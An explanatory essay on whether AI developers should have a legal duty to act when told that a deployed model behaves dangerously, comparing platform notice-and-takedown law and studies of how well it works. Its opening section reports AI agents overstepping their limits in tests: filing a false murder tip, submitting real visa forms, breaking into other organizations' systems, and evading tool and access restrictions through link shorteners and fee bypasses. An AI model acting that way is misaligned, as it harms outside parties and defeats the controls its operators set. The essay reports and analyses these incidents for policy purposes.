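# Notice-and-Action Duties for Developers of Deployed AI Models

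## What would a duty to act on notice require of an AI developer?

A duty to act on notice is a legal obligation that begins when someone tells a company about a harm. The company must then assess the harm and respond within a certain time. Online platforms in many countries already have a similar duty to deal promptly with unlawful content once they learn of it. A newer question is whether a company that trains AI models should have such a duty when it hears that a model in public use behaves dangerously. A series of incidents in 2026 made this a practical question.

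The duty starts when a developer receives a notice, which is a message from outside the company that its service or model has done, or can do, something harmful. An incident report goes the other way, from the developer to an authority or the public. The best-documented case of 2026 involved an incident report but no notice.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was using its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia Police Department collects tips about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled out the form and indicated that it might know something about one of the murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government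 websites* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank.

Anthropic detected the tip in late September, according to the dates in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police had not known about the tip until then. They searched the site's records, found the submission marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them.

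Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts a set of such episodes into four categories. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee that restricted access to data, or used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its page-fetching tool. According to Hoefer, one model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a State Department form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real one. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

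Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the incidents to be minimal. It said it was modifying its training to make such behavior less likely, and *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The police, however, criticized the company for taking two months to report the tip, according to *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026). Their statement referred to "real victims, grieving families".

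### Where the time went

The complaint about two months (the dates actually give 81 days) combines periods that call for different remedies. The event was detected after about ten weeks, and the people affected were told perhaps one or two weeks later. The time from detection to a response is less certain, but news of the restriction on web access was out by October 10, so it was at most about three weeks, with the retraining still under way. Anthropic therefore did not know about the event for most of the delay.

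A duty to act on notice governs what a company does once it knows of a problem, so it does little about the time before that. In Philadelphia, nobody could have told Anthropic, because the police had only an anonymous message in a spam folder and no reason to connect it with an AI company. Read strictly, the duty would never have begun, since Anthropic found the tip itself rather than hearing of it from outside. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide whether a company's own discoveries also trigger the duty. It would be odd if they did not, because a developer that learned of a fault from its own logs would then owe less than one that learned of it from a stranger's email.

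How long detection takes also depends on how thoroughly the company searches. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The company found three of them in a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including a fourth incident from January. Staff found the set only in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which a first pass flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and found nothing else as serious. It published these results on September 9, and the Philadelphia tip came to light later that month.

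Other companies have been slow to disclose incidents after learning of them. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI discovered that one of its agents (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then did so by email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. A legal deadline that started when the developer learned of the incident would have made a real difference in the Australian case, while in Philadelphia it might have saved a week.

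### Model, product and version

A model is the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A product is the system people use, which combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters, and often tools such as a web browser. A version is a particular state of a model or product. Companies retrain and re-release often, so a fault in one version may be gone from the next or come back in a later one.

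The developer trains the model, and the deployer offers it to users in a product. When someone chats with Claude on Anthropic's own site, Anthropic is both. If a travel agency builds a booking assistant on Claude, Anthropic is the developer and the agency is the deployer.

Many products can run on one model. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Haiku 4.5* (2026), a log entry about an ordinary outage in February, lists what a fault in that model affected: the chat site, the console for programmers, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, a coding tool, and a product for government. An outage is not dangerous behavior, but a bad tendency that comes from training could affect the same products, as well as those other firms have built on the model. A flaw in one product's filter would affect only that product. A member of the public who reports that "Claude did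 this" usually cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or the filter.

The same model can be riskier in one setting than in another. Anthropic notes that the models in the security tests ran without the safeguards that ship with its released models, which is standard practice for such tests.

"Harmful behavior" also needs defining. "Flaw" is a useful broad term for a condition or behavior of an AI system that lets someone, or the system itself, violate a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed. An incident is an event that caused harm or broke a policy, and a near miss is an event that could have done so but did not. The Philadelphia tip was an incident under these definitions, even though it was marked as spam, because the model gave the police false information.

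In October 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, National Institute of Standards and Technology, and National Security Agency issued joint guidance that uses a narrower definition and is voluntary for AI developers. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator had set. An incident counts even if nobody outside the company is affected, but not if an adversary's instructions were the primary cause. That exclusion makes sense for studying models that cross boundaries unprompted, but it would make the definition a poor trigger for a duty to act on notice. Much of what an outsider might want to report is that a user can talk a public model into something dangerous, and the developer can often do something about that.

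### Correcting, warning and reporting

A duty to "act" may mean any of three duties. Under a duty to correct, the developer must take corrective action, meaning any step that stops or reduces the harmful behavior, from adding a filter to withdrawing the model or product completely. Under a duty to warn, it must tell the people whom the behavior has harmed or may harm. Under a duty to report, it must tell an authority.

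Anthropic did some of each in October. It changed its training, restricted web access, notified every government agency involved, and briefed the White House. Although the Philadelphia police are an authority, Anthropic contacted them as the owners of a website that had received a false statement, so this was a warning.

These duties are worth separating because they require different amounts of knowledge and can therefore be met at different speeds. Anthropic could warn the police as soon as it knew that its model had sent the tip, but it needed a diagnosis to correct the model. It traced most of the episodes to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around the restriction instead of stopping. Blocking one website is quick, but training a general tendency out of a model takes longer, and it is harder to know when the tendency is gone. OpenAI's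 error in Australia was to delay its warning while it investigated. It later apologized and, according to Fischer and Presta, admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Reporting also lets an authority that hears from every developer see whether an apparently isolated incident, such as a visa form on the wrong website, is part of a pattern. Hoefer makes the same case for collecting near misses, but acknowledges that a candid report on what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is just as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor. Warnings can stay more private than reports. Anthropic, for example, did not name the affected organizations in its public account, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

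So a developer could perform any one of these duties and neglect the rest. It could repair a model without telling anyone, or notify every victim and leave the model unchanged. Official language tends to blur the distinction between these duties. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the administration took a more active stance after Anthropic's disclosures. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Disclosure is a duty to report, but remedying harm could mean withdrawing 20 stray visa applications or changing the model that filed them. The state and European rules that Fischer and Presta survey are almost entirely about reports.

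### From tests to public products

Everything Anthropic disclosed on October 9 happened in evaluations or internal use, where the developer runs the model, keeps the transcripts, and can turn off internet access without affecting customers. These cases may therefore be weak evidence about models in public use.

Haiku 4.5 was publicly available, though. Anthropic had released it nine months before the tip, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes it as particularly effective at computer use. It was still deployed four days after the tip, when an outage recorded in Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5* (2026) interrupted it on the company's chat site and in its other products. The copy under test may have had different settings or safeguards, and the episode does not prove that customers' copies were filing false tips. But a habit of working around obstacles,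 if training produced it, is not obviously confined to the test environment, and a product that browses the web for its user will encounter many forms.

Each step gets harder with a public product. The deployer may hold the records the developer needs. The person harmed may not be a customer of either company, as was the case with the Philadelphia police. Cutting off web access would break the product for everyone who uses it properly. But outsiders are much more likely to learn of a problem first, which is the best reason to think notices could do some good.

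### The proposal in its plainest form

The developer must assess the claim, address it and reply to the sender within a set time of receiving a valid notice.

Suppose the travel agency's booking assistant starts sending invented tips to a police website, and a detective traces them and emails the developer. The law would first have to say whether that email is a valid notice. The detective has only a few lines of text and a timestamp, so a rule that required steps for reproducing the fault would exclude the email. But if the law accepted any complaint, the developer might receive more than it could read. The law would also have to say where to send notices, since a message to a general inbox can sit unread.

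Somebody also has to decide when the developer counts as knowing about a fault. It might be when the email arrives, when an employee opens it, or only when engineers confirm the fault. Confirmation can take a while, because the agency has the logs and because a model may give different answers to the same input, so failing to reproduce the behavior proves little. The deadline for acting should presumably depend on how serious the fault is. But Anthropic and the Philadelphia police judged the seriousness of one false tip quite differently, and letting a developer rate its own incidents would in effect let it set its own deadlines.

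What counts as a response is just as unsettled. The developer could block the police site, add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. The agency could also switch off its assistant, so it is unclear which company owes the duty. Perhaps the developer may also be allowed to investigate the claim and change nothing. It needs some freedom to do so because some notices will be mistaken or malicious, and a company that fears penalties will be tempted to block harmless uses to be safe. On platforms, removing lawful content for this reason is called over-removal.

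Finally, the detective gets an answer but may be dissatisfied with it. The plain version of the proposal leaves open whether the detective can then appeal, sue or complain to a regulator. It also leaves open whether a developer that met its deadline can still be held liable for the tips its model had already sent.

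## How does notice-and-takedown work on online platforms?

For online platforms, lawmakers have already settled most of the questions that the detective's email raises. They settled them differently for copyright, in European law on illegal content, and in a recent US law on intimate images. For defamation and many other harms, US law instead lets a platform ignore a notice without becoming liable.

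### The copyright bargain

The best-known notice system is section 512 of US copyright law, which Congress enacted in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Hosts, the companies that store what users upload, had risked owing damages for infringing copies they had never looked at. Section 512(c) gives them a safe harbor, meaning conditional protection from liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" in which hosts are protected from most forms of liability in exchange for cooperating with copyright owners.

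GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* sets out the statute's conditions. The host must not know that the material is infringing, or be aware of facts that make the infringement apparent. If it learns of the infringement, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. It must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must also respond expeditiously to a proper notice, and it must name an agent to receive notices, both on its website and in a public directory that the Copyright Office keeps, so that senders can find where to send them.

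Suppose a photographer finds one of their pictures on a stranger's page. The photographer writes to the agent, and the notice must contain:

- a signature;
- the identity of the copyrighted work;
- the identity of the infringing material, with enough information to locate it;
- contact details;
- a statement of good-faith belief that nobody authorized the use;
- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender may act for the copyright owner.

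The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim of authority to act, not to the claim of infringement. A notice that falls well short of the listed requirements does not count as evidence that the host knew of the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work and the material and gives contact details, the host must promptly try to reach the sender or otherwise help complete it, even if the signature is missing.

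The host then takes the picture down "expeditiously", which Congress did not define in hours or days. The host must promptly tell the user, who can send a counter-notice. The counter-notice must identify the removed material, give the user's name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and state under penalty of perjury that the user believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification. The host forwards it to the photographer and must restore the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the photographer reports having sued to stop the user. A host that skips these steps loses its protection against a claim by the user.

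The host passes documents between the two parties and leaves any real dispute to a court, so it does not have to decide who is right. The procedure burdens users whose material is lawful. Their material stays offline for about two weeks after they object, and they must give their home address to the person who complained.

Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that content is infringing must pay damages, including legal fees, to those injured by the resulting removal. The same penalty applies to a user who lies in a counter-notice. The penalty is a narrow deterrent because "knowingly" excludes careless senders who honestly believe their claims.

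A host must also adopt, publicize and reasonably implement a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances". Congress did not define how many infringements make someone a repeat infringer. This policy is the only part of the procedure that deals with the infringing user as well as the individual item. The safe harbor does not require the host to look for infringement.

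Section 512 does not require hosts to remove anything. A host that ignores the photographer's notice loses its safe harbor, but the photographer still has to prove infringement in court, and the host keeps every other defense it had. The system works because hosts already feared copyright damages. A similar safe harbor would influence AI developers only to the extent that they expected to be liable without it.

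### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, an October 2022 regulation that EUR-Lex (2026) lists as in force, covers all illegal content. Article 6, in the text that the Council of the European Union published, resembles the American bargain. A host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request as long as it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. To be protected against a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it must act expeditiously or lose the protection. A host does not lose protection merely because it knows in a general way that people misuse its service, or because it searches for illegal content in good faith. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor.

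Article 16 goes further than the DMCA. Every host must give anyone, not only the person harmed, an easy electronic way to report a specific item as illegal. The form must let the sender provide an explanation of why the content is illegal, its exact electronic location, their name and email address, and a statement that they believe the notice is accurate and complete. Reports of child sexual abuse material can be anonymous.

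A notice gives a host knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognize the illegality from the notice "without a detailed legal examination". A link to a post that threatens to kill a named person would probably meet this test. A complaint that a restaurant review is defamatory might not, because the host would first have to find out what happened at the restaurant. This test depends on how much the notice proves, whereas the validity of a DMCA notice depends mainly on its form. For complaints about AI behavior, the test based on proof seems the better starting point.

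The host must confirm receipt of the notice, decide in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and tell the sender what it decided and how to contest the decision. The Act sets no fixed deadline, although under one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), hosts are expected to act without delay on threats to life or safety. A host may leave the content up if it disagrees with the notice, but a host that ignores notices breaks the law even if every complaint is baseless. Search Engine Journal reports that fines for the largest services can reach 6% of global annual revenue.

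A host that restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons describing the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automated tools, the legal or contractual ground and the ways to appeal. The remaining protections apply only to online platforms, meaning hosts that also spread users' content to the public, and small companies are mostly exempt. For at least six months after a decision, the user or the person who sent the notice can complain to the platform free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the answer. Either can also go to court at any stage, or to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The outside body's decision is not binding, but a platform that loses pays the fees. A user who loses owes the platform nothing unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

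Platforms must first process notices from "trusted flaggers", which are organizations that a national regulator has recognized for their expertise, independence from platforms, and care in reporting. A trusted flagger must publish a yearly account of what it reported, and the regulator can suspend or revoke its status if its notices are often inaccurate. If a person frequently sends manifestly unfounded notices, a platform must warn them and then stop handling their notices for a reasonable period. The platform has to weigh the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the person's notices, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. Platforms must treat users who frequently post manifestly illegal content in much the same way.

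Under Article 18, a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also promptly inform the police or judicial authorities, even if it has already removed the content.

### Does the Act cover what a chatbot writes?

The Digital Services Act regulates intermediaries, which carry, store or help people find information that others provide. A chatbot composes its own answers, so it does not fit this category neatly. Article 6 shields a host from liability only for information that a user provided, and a recital excludes information that comes from the service provider itself. A developer facing a claim over its chatbot's answer would therefore have trouble relying on Article 6.

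The duty to handle notices raises the same difficulty. Article 16 binds hosts, and the Act defines hosting as storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. A user's prompt or uploaded photo fits that definition, but the model's reply does not obviously do so. But if the user posts the reply on a social network, it becomes ordinary user content there, and anyone can report it to the network.

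The latest official decision leaves this mostly unresolved. The European Commission announced on August 31, 2026 that ChatGPT was now a "very large online search engine", a label for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This brought the number of services under the Act's strictest rules to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The Commission regards ChatGPT as a hybrid service that responds to prompts partly by searching the web.

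By January 2027, OpenAI must meet additional obligations, including assessing and reducing the service's "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or to elections. None of these obligations requires OpenAI to act when someone complains about a particular answer. It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT they cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there, and that the Commission may never designate the chat function. They see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway. Even then, the Act would require OpenAI to manage the risks of generated text but would not give a person harmed by that text a way to have it corrected.

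Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would change more, because platforms are hosts and must accept notices. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposed treating it as a hybrid of platform and search engine, partly because it offers custom applications and persistent conversations. Before the designation, Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quoted a Commission source as saying that the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. The rules for a model's false statement could therefore depend on whether the company offers the chatbot on its own or within a social network.

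### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The strictest deadline comes from the US Take It Down Act, which covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including realistic fakes made with AI. The president signed it on May 19, 2025. Its criminal ban on publishing such images took effect immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). Platforms had one year from enactment to set up a removal process, so their duty has applied since May 19, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice and removal process requirement for platforms*, the Act covers platforms that host user-generated content and make it publicly accessible.

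Under the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), the person in the image, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed written request. They must identify the image, give enough information to locate it, include contact details, and state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent, with any information that helps the platform check this. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours of receiving a valid request. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove "known identical copies".

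A fixed deadline is easier to defend for intimate images than for copyright or defamation, because the person pictured usually knows whether they consented and the image can do most of its damage within days. But some requests will be mistaken or false, and the removal procedure has few safeguards against them. It has no counter-notice or waiting period, doesn't require the platform to tell the person who posted the image, and lacks the DMCA's damages for knowing misrepresentation. A platform that removes an image in good faith is immune even if the image turns out to be lawful, so a platform that is still unsure near the 48-hour deadline has a strong reason to remove it.

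Unlike section 512, the Act imposes a full legal duty. It treats a platform that fails to comply reasonably like a business that breaks a federal rule against unfair or deceptive practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the requirement. Newsroom America reported FTC warning letters to a dozen websites on May 20, the day after the deadline for setting up the process. Since September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) has told people to report a platform to the agency if their request goes unanswered for 48 hours.

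The law's removal rule covers only platforms where the image appears. If someone makes a fake nude with an image generator and posts it on a social network, the network has 48 hours to act. The generator's developer has no duty under the rule unless it also runs such a platform, even though the victim may be just as able to tell the developer what its product does.

### Zeran and the case against liability on notice

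Congress took a different approach to most other unlawful speech in Section 230 of the Communications Act, from 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Section 230 does not affect intellectual property or federal criminal law, so the DMCA can operate beside it. Congress did not specify what happens when the service has received a warning.

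The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, answered that question in 1997 in *Zeran v. America Online*. Six days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person posted an ad on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless jokes about the attack. The ad gave buyers the phone number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran alerted AOL, which promised to take the message down, but similar ones soon appeared. Within days, he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. Zeran sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly, refusing to print a retraction and failing to screen for new ones.

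Defamation law has long distinguished publishers from distributors. A newspaper is liable for what it publishes, while a bookshop is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a book is defamatory. Zeran's lawyers argued that Congress had protected online services only as publishers, leaving them liable as distributors once someone notified them of defamatory material. The court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher for this purpose, so section 230 protected AOL even after notice.

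The judges also thought liability on notice would defeat the purpose of the law. Each complaint would require a quick investigation, a legal judgment about defamation and an immediate decision about whether to keep the post. A print publisher might manage this, but a service carrying millions of messages could not. Since the service would risk liability only by leaving a message up, it would tend to remove whatever people complained about, true or false. Anyone could therefore use notices, which are free to send, against speech they disliked. Services would also have a reason to stop screening their own boards, because anything they found could later be used to prove they knew about it.

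These were predictions, since the court had no working notice system for defamation to examine. Later legislators tried to address several of the problems it predicted. The Digital Services Act protects hosts that investigate voluntarily, gives users an appeal against wrongful removal and makes platforms suspend people who abuse notices. It does less to reduce the burden of judging disputed claims. How well such safeguards work has to be judged from the record of existing systems. The drawback of the court's own rule is clearer. Zeran had warned the only company able to stop the messages and still had no claim against it, while the person who wrote them remained unidentified.

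The course page *Safe Harbors and Chilling Effects* asks students why copyright and defamation might deserve different treatment. Part of the reason is probably that a host can often check a copyright claim by comparing two files, although fair use complicates this, whereas defamation usually depends on facts the host cannot see. A report about a dangerous model resembles a defamation claim in that somebody has to investigate it. But a developer is usually better placed than anyone else to test its own model, while AOL had no special ability to find out who was selling T-shirts. The court's first argument is therefore weaker when an AI developer receives the notice, though the worries about excessive caution and malicious notices remain. Whether section 230 protects a developer from claims over words its own model produced is a separate legal dispute.

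### What these rules take for granted

Under all these rules, a notice concerns a single item, such as a song, post or photograph. A dangerous tendency in a model is closer to a probability. It may appear in one conversation in ten thousand, in different words each time, so it can't be identified with any one answer.

The item also has a location. The DMCA and the Take It Down Act require a notice to include enough information to find it, and the Digital Services Act calls for the exact web address. Even the rule on identical copies depends on matching one file with another. The detective's few lines of text and timestamp do not identify any such location in the model.

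On an online platform, a third party posts the disputed item. This is why it seems fair to protect the host until it knows about the item, and why section 230 refers to information from "another" provider. The platform can also notify the third party, hear their response and, if necessary, ban them. When a model writes harmful text, the user may have asked for it, but the developer trained the model. There is no independent speaker to send a counter-notice, and if the developer blocks too much, other users lose out and may never hear of the complaint.

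Finally, the remedy under notice-and-takedown is to remove the material. A host can delete a photograph without affecting the rest of its site, and the person who complained can check the web address to confirm that it is gone. Deleting the false tip from the Philadelphia police's server would not have changed Haiku 4.5, which would have been just as likely to write another.

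## How well have notice systems worked on platforms?

When the law backs a notice, a platform may act on it within a day. But platforms also remove content in response to false or doubtful claims, and illegal posts can stay online for months, often before anyone reports them. The evidence comes from a handful of studies, most of which observed one platform or one kind of notice, though the judges in *Zeran* had less evidence than this.

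### The same pictures, reported two ways

The best evidence that penalties matter is an experiment on X, formerly Twitter. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and ran facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts. They reported the 25 posts from half of the accounts as copyright infringement and the other 25 as non-consensual nudity, which X's own rules forbid.

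X removed every post in the copyright group within 25 hours, the fastest after about 13 hours. It removed none of the posts in the nudity group during the three weeks the researchers watched. It temporarily suspended the five accounts accused of infringement but took no action against the other five.

A host that ignores a copyright notice can lose its safe harbor, but in 2024 no federal law penalized X for ignoring a report under its own nudity policy. Li, the lead researcher, gave this explanation in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026): "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't."

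That is probably right, but the two groups differed in more than their legal backing. X's nudity form asked for official identification, which an invented person cannot have, and its copyright form did not. The copyright message was also longer, because X had answered a shorter trial version by asking for more information. X removed all the copies of a given picture within minutes, so the 25 removals may reflect only about five decisions. The posts had around eight views each, and X might have treated a widely shared image differently. Even so, X left all 25 nudity reports unanswered for three weeks, which shows that this reporting channel was not working.

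Copyright law is a poor substitute for a working reporting channel. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so victims can use it only for pictures they took themselves. X also gives the complainant's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture. In trials before the main experiment, reporting one copy of a picture did not lead X to remove an identical copy, even when the same account had posted both.

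X's fast response in the experiment would have helped someone lying about who owned a picture as much as it would help a victim. The researchers signed the 25 copyright notices in the names of people who did not exist and gave randomly generated street addresses, but X still removed the posts and suspended the accounts.

### The Take It Down Act since May 2026

Under the Take It Down Act, platforms that fail to act on valid reports of intimate images have since faced penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to Hindi. ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the FTC sent reminders to large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, a week before the duty to act took effect. When enforcement began, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act on valid requests or have no process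 for making them.

The next day, the agency sent letters to a dozen companies. According to The Record, it asked them to give each request an identifying number, so that victims can follow its progress, and to provide a way to request removal directly from the image. It also urged them to share hashes, which are short codes computed from image files, so that other platforms can recognize the same picture. Sharing hashes would help with the duplicates that X left up in 2024, although Li and colleagues note that an edited copy can escape matching.

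Some sites would ignore any notice. In June the Justice Department seized domains that had published fake nudes of women without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). The department used criminal law, so the seizures are not evidence of how well the removal process works.

The FTC's letters and complaint website suggest that the agency takes the law seriously, but they don't show how many images platforms now remove in time or how many requests are false. Repeating the X experiment would be a cheap way to measure timely removals.

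Li told Hindi that a law requiring fast removals "risks creating collateral damage". Li is also concerned that the Act leaves victims to search for the images, report them, check the result, and start again when the images reappear on another site.

### How long illegal posts stay online

The X experiment measured the time from report to removal, but a post may have been online long before anyone reported it. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured the whole period from posting to removal. It used a public database where the Digital Services Act requires platforms to submit their reasons for removing content. The study selected the 2024 entries in which a platform gave illegality as the reason, and fitted a curve to the delays to estimate each platform's average.

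| Platform | Records collected | Estimated average time online |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 90,409 | 6 days |
| Facebook | 8,613 | 31 days |
| Instagram | 3,005 | 87 days |
| Snapchat | 2,142 | 136 days |
| YouTube | 408,400 | 286 days |

Truong and colleagues consider these estimates optimistic, because the curve gives too little weight to the posts that stayed up longest.

They also simulated how illegal posts spread through a network of about 10,000 accounts, built from real Twitter data. Each simulated user could post, share something from their feed, or do nothing, while the platform removed illegal posts at varying speeds. If removal took less than nine hours on average, it eliminated at least 95% of the illegal content users would otherwise have seen. If it took a day, the number of users who saw any illegal content fell by only about 60%. If it took more than about 46 days, it made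 almost no difference.

I would not apply that last result to every platform.

The simulated users saw only content shared by accounts they followed, whereas people also find YouTube videos through search and recommendations long after they are uploaded. Removing an old video can therefore still prevent many views. Correcting an old fault in an AI model can likewise prevent harm, since the fault can cause new harm for as long as people use the model.

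Truong and colleagues think that much of the delay comes before anyone detects or reports the content. Most platforms' 2024 transparency reports gave a median response time of less than 24 hours after a notice. In 2022 reports under German and Austrian law, platforms said they removed 80% of illegal content within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these figures. If they are roughly right, a tighter deadline for responding to notices would shorten only the smaller part of the delay, much as it would have in Philadelphia.

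Platforms did not consistently remove clear violations faster than less clear ones. TikTok took an average of one day to remove content that endangered children and 54 days to remove fraud, which can require investigation. But it removed defamation, where the facts are often disputed, slightly faster than terrorist content. YouTube took 12 days to remove hate speech and 276 to remove copyright violations, although a copied song is usually easier to identify than unlawful hatred. The most likely explanation is that copyright owners often discover old uploads late. Platforms may judge clear violations faster once someone reports them, but the database does not record when content was reported.

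### Finding the form

If much of the delay comes before a notice, it matters how easily people can send one. For *Reporting Revenge Porn* (2021), De Angeli, Falduti and colleagues had a legal expert try the reporting tools of 45 platforms. Only 24 let users report a particular image or video, and only seven of those had an option that clearly described intimate images shared without consent. Reporting an item took up to six steps. The sample included obscure sites devoted to abusive images, so the results make ordinary platforms look worse than they were. The survey also predates the Digital Services Act and the Take It Down Act.

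Some of these obstacles remained after the survey. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the Digital Services Act's rules on notices. It objected to unnecessary steps in their tools for flagging illegal content, and to "dark patterns", designs that confuse or discourage users. Meta, which owns both services, disputed the finding.

In the United States, Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* noted that Bluesky required people to log in to report a fake nude, though a victim may not have an account. Another platform told Indicator that it would accept reports from people who were not logged in from May 19, the day the removal duty took effect. This suggests that a legal deadline can lead platforms to improve their reporting forms as well as respond faster.

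Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large social networks to remove obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and most other illegal content within seven days, until the Digital Services Act replaced it in 2024. In the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about 1,704 items, while Twitter reported about 265,000. Facebook had put its NetzDG form on a separate page, whereas Twitter had built the option into its ordinary reporting menu. In 2019, German authorities fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete complaint figures. A low number of notices can therefore mean that a form is hard to find, and regulators should not take it as a sign that a service is safe.

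### Automated notices and doubtful claims

A form that is easy to fill in also lets in bad notices. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the largest study of their quality. The researchers drew a random sample from more than 108 million copyright removal requests that companies had submitted over six months to Lumen, a public archive. Most of the requests concerned Google's web search. The researchers and a team of law graduate students checked the sampled requests by hand.

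All of the requests in this sample appeared to come from automated systems, which search for copies of films, music and other works and send complaints without a person reading each one. In 4.2% of the requests, the material did not match the work the sender said it had copied. That suggests about 4.5 million such errors in the full set, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million. A larger share, 28.4%, had other features that made their validity questionable. Some did not properly identify the work or the alleged copy, and about 7% targeted material that might have been lawful as fair use. A few senders were still complaining about websites that had closed long before.

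People who sent requests without automated systems did no better. In a separate sample of requests about Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% raised serious questions. One person had sent nearly 53% of the sample, and none of her requests was really about copyright. Without her requests, the share was still 36.8%. The requests in this sample affected ordinary speech more than the automated ones did, because they tended to target blogs, personal websites and social media posts, while the automated ones mostly targeted file-sharing sites.

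A court might have upheld many of the claims counted as questionable, and the percentages describe requests, not removals. In *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a critic writing for Nova Southeastern University objected to news reports that almost 30% of all piracy notices were faulty, since the sample came mainly from notices to Google. That is a fair objection to the news reports, but it does not undermine the finding about the notices the researchers examined. Google helped pay for the study, but Urban and colleagues say that it neither directed the work nor saw the results before publication.

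They also surveyed or interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices. Most of the providers still received few enough notices for staff to read them. Those that received hundreds of thousands or millions used automated systems to process them, and many of those notices had themselves been sent automatically. Some providers went further than the law required and filtered uploads or let trusted copyright owners remove material directly. Smaller companies worried that a sharp rise in notices would force them to buy systems they could not afford. An AI developer with a public reporting form would have reason to share that worry, because AI tools have made it much easier to produce plausible complaints in bulk.

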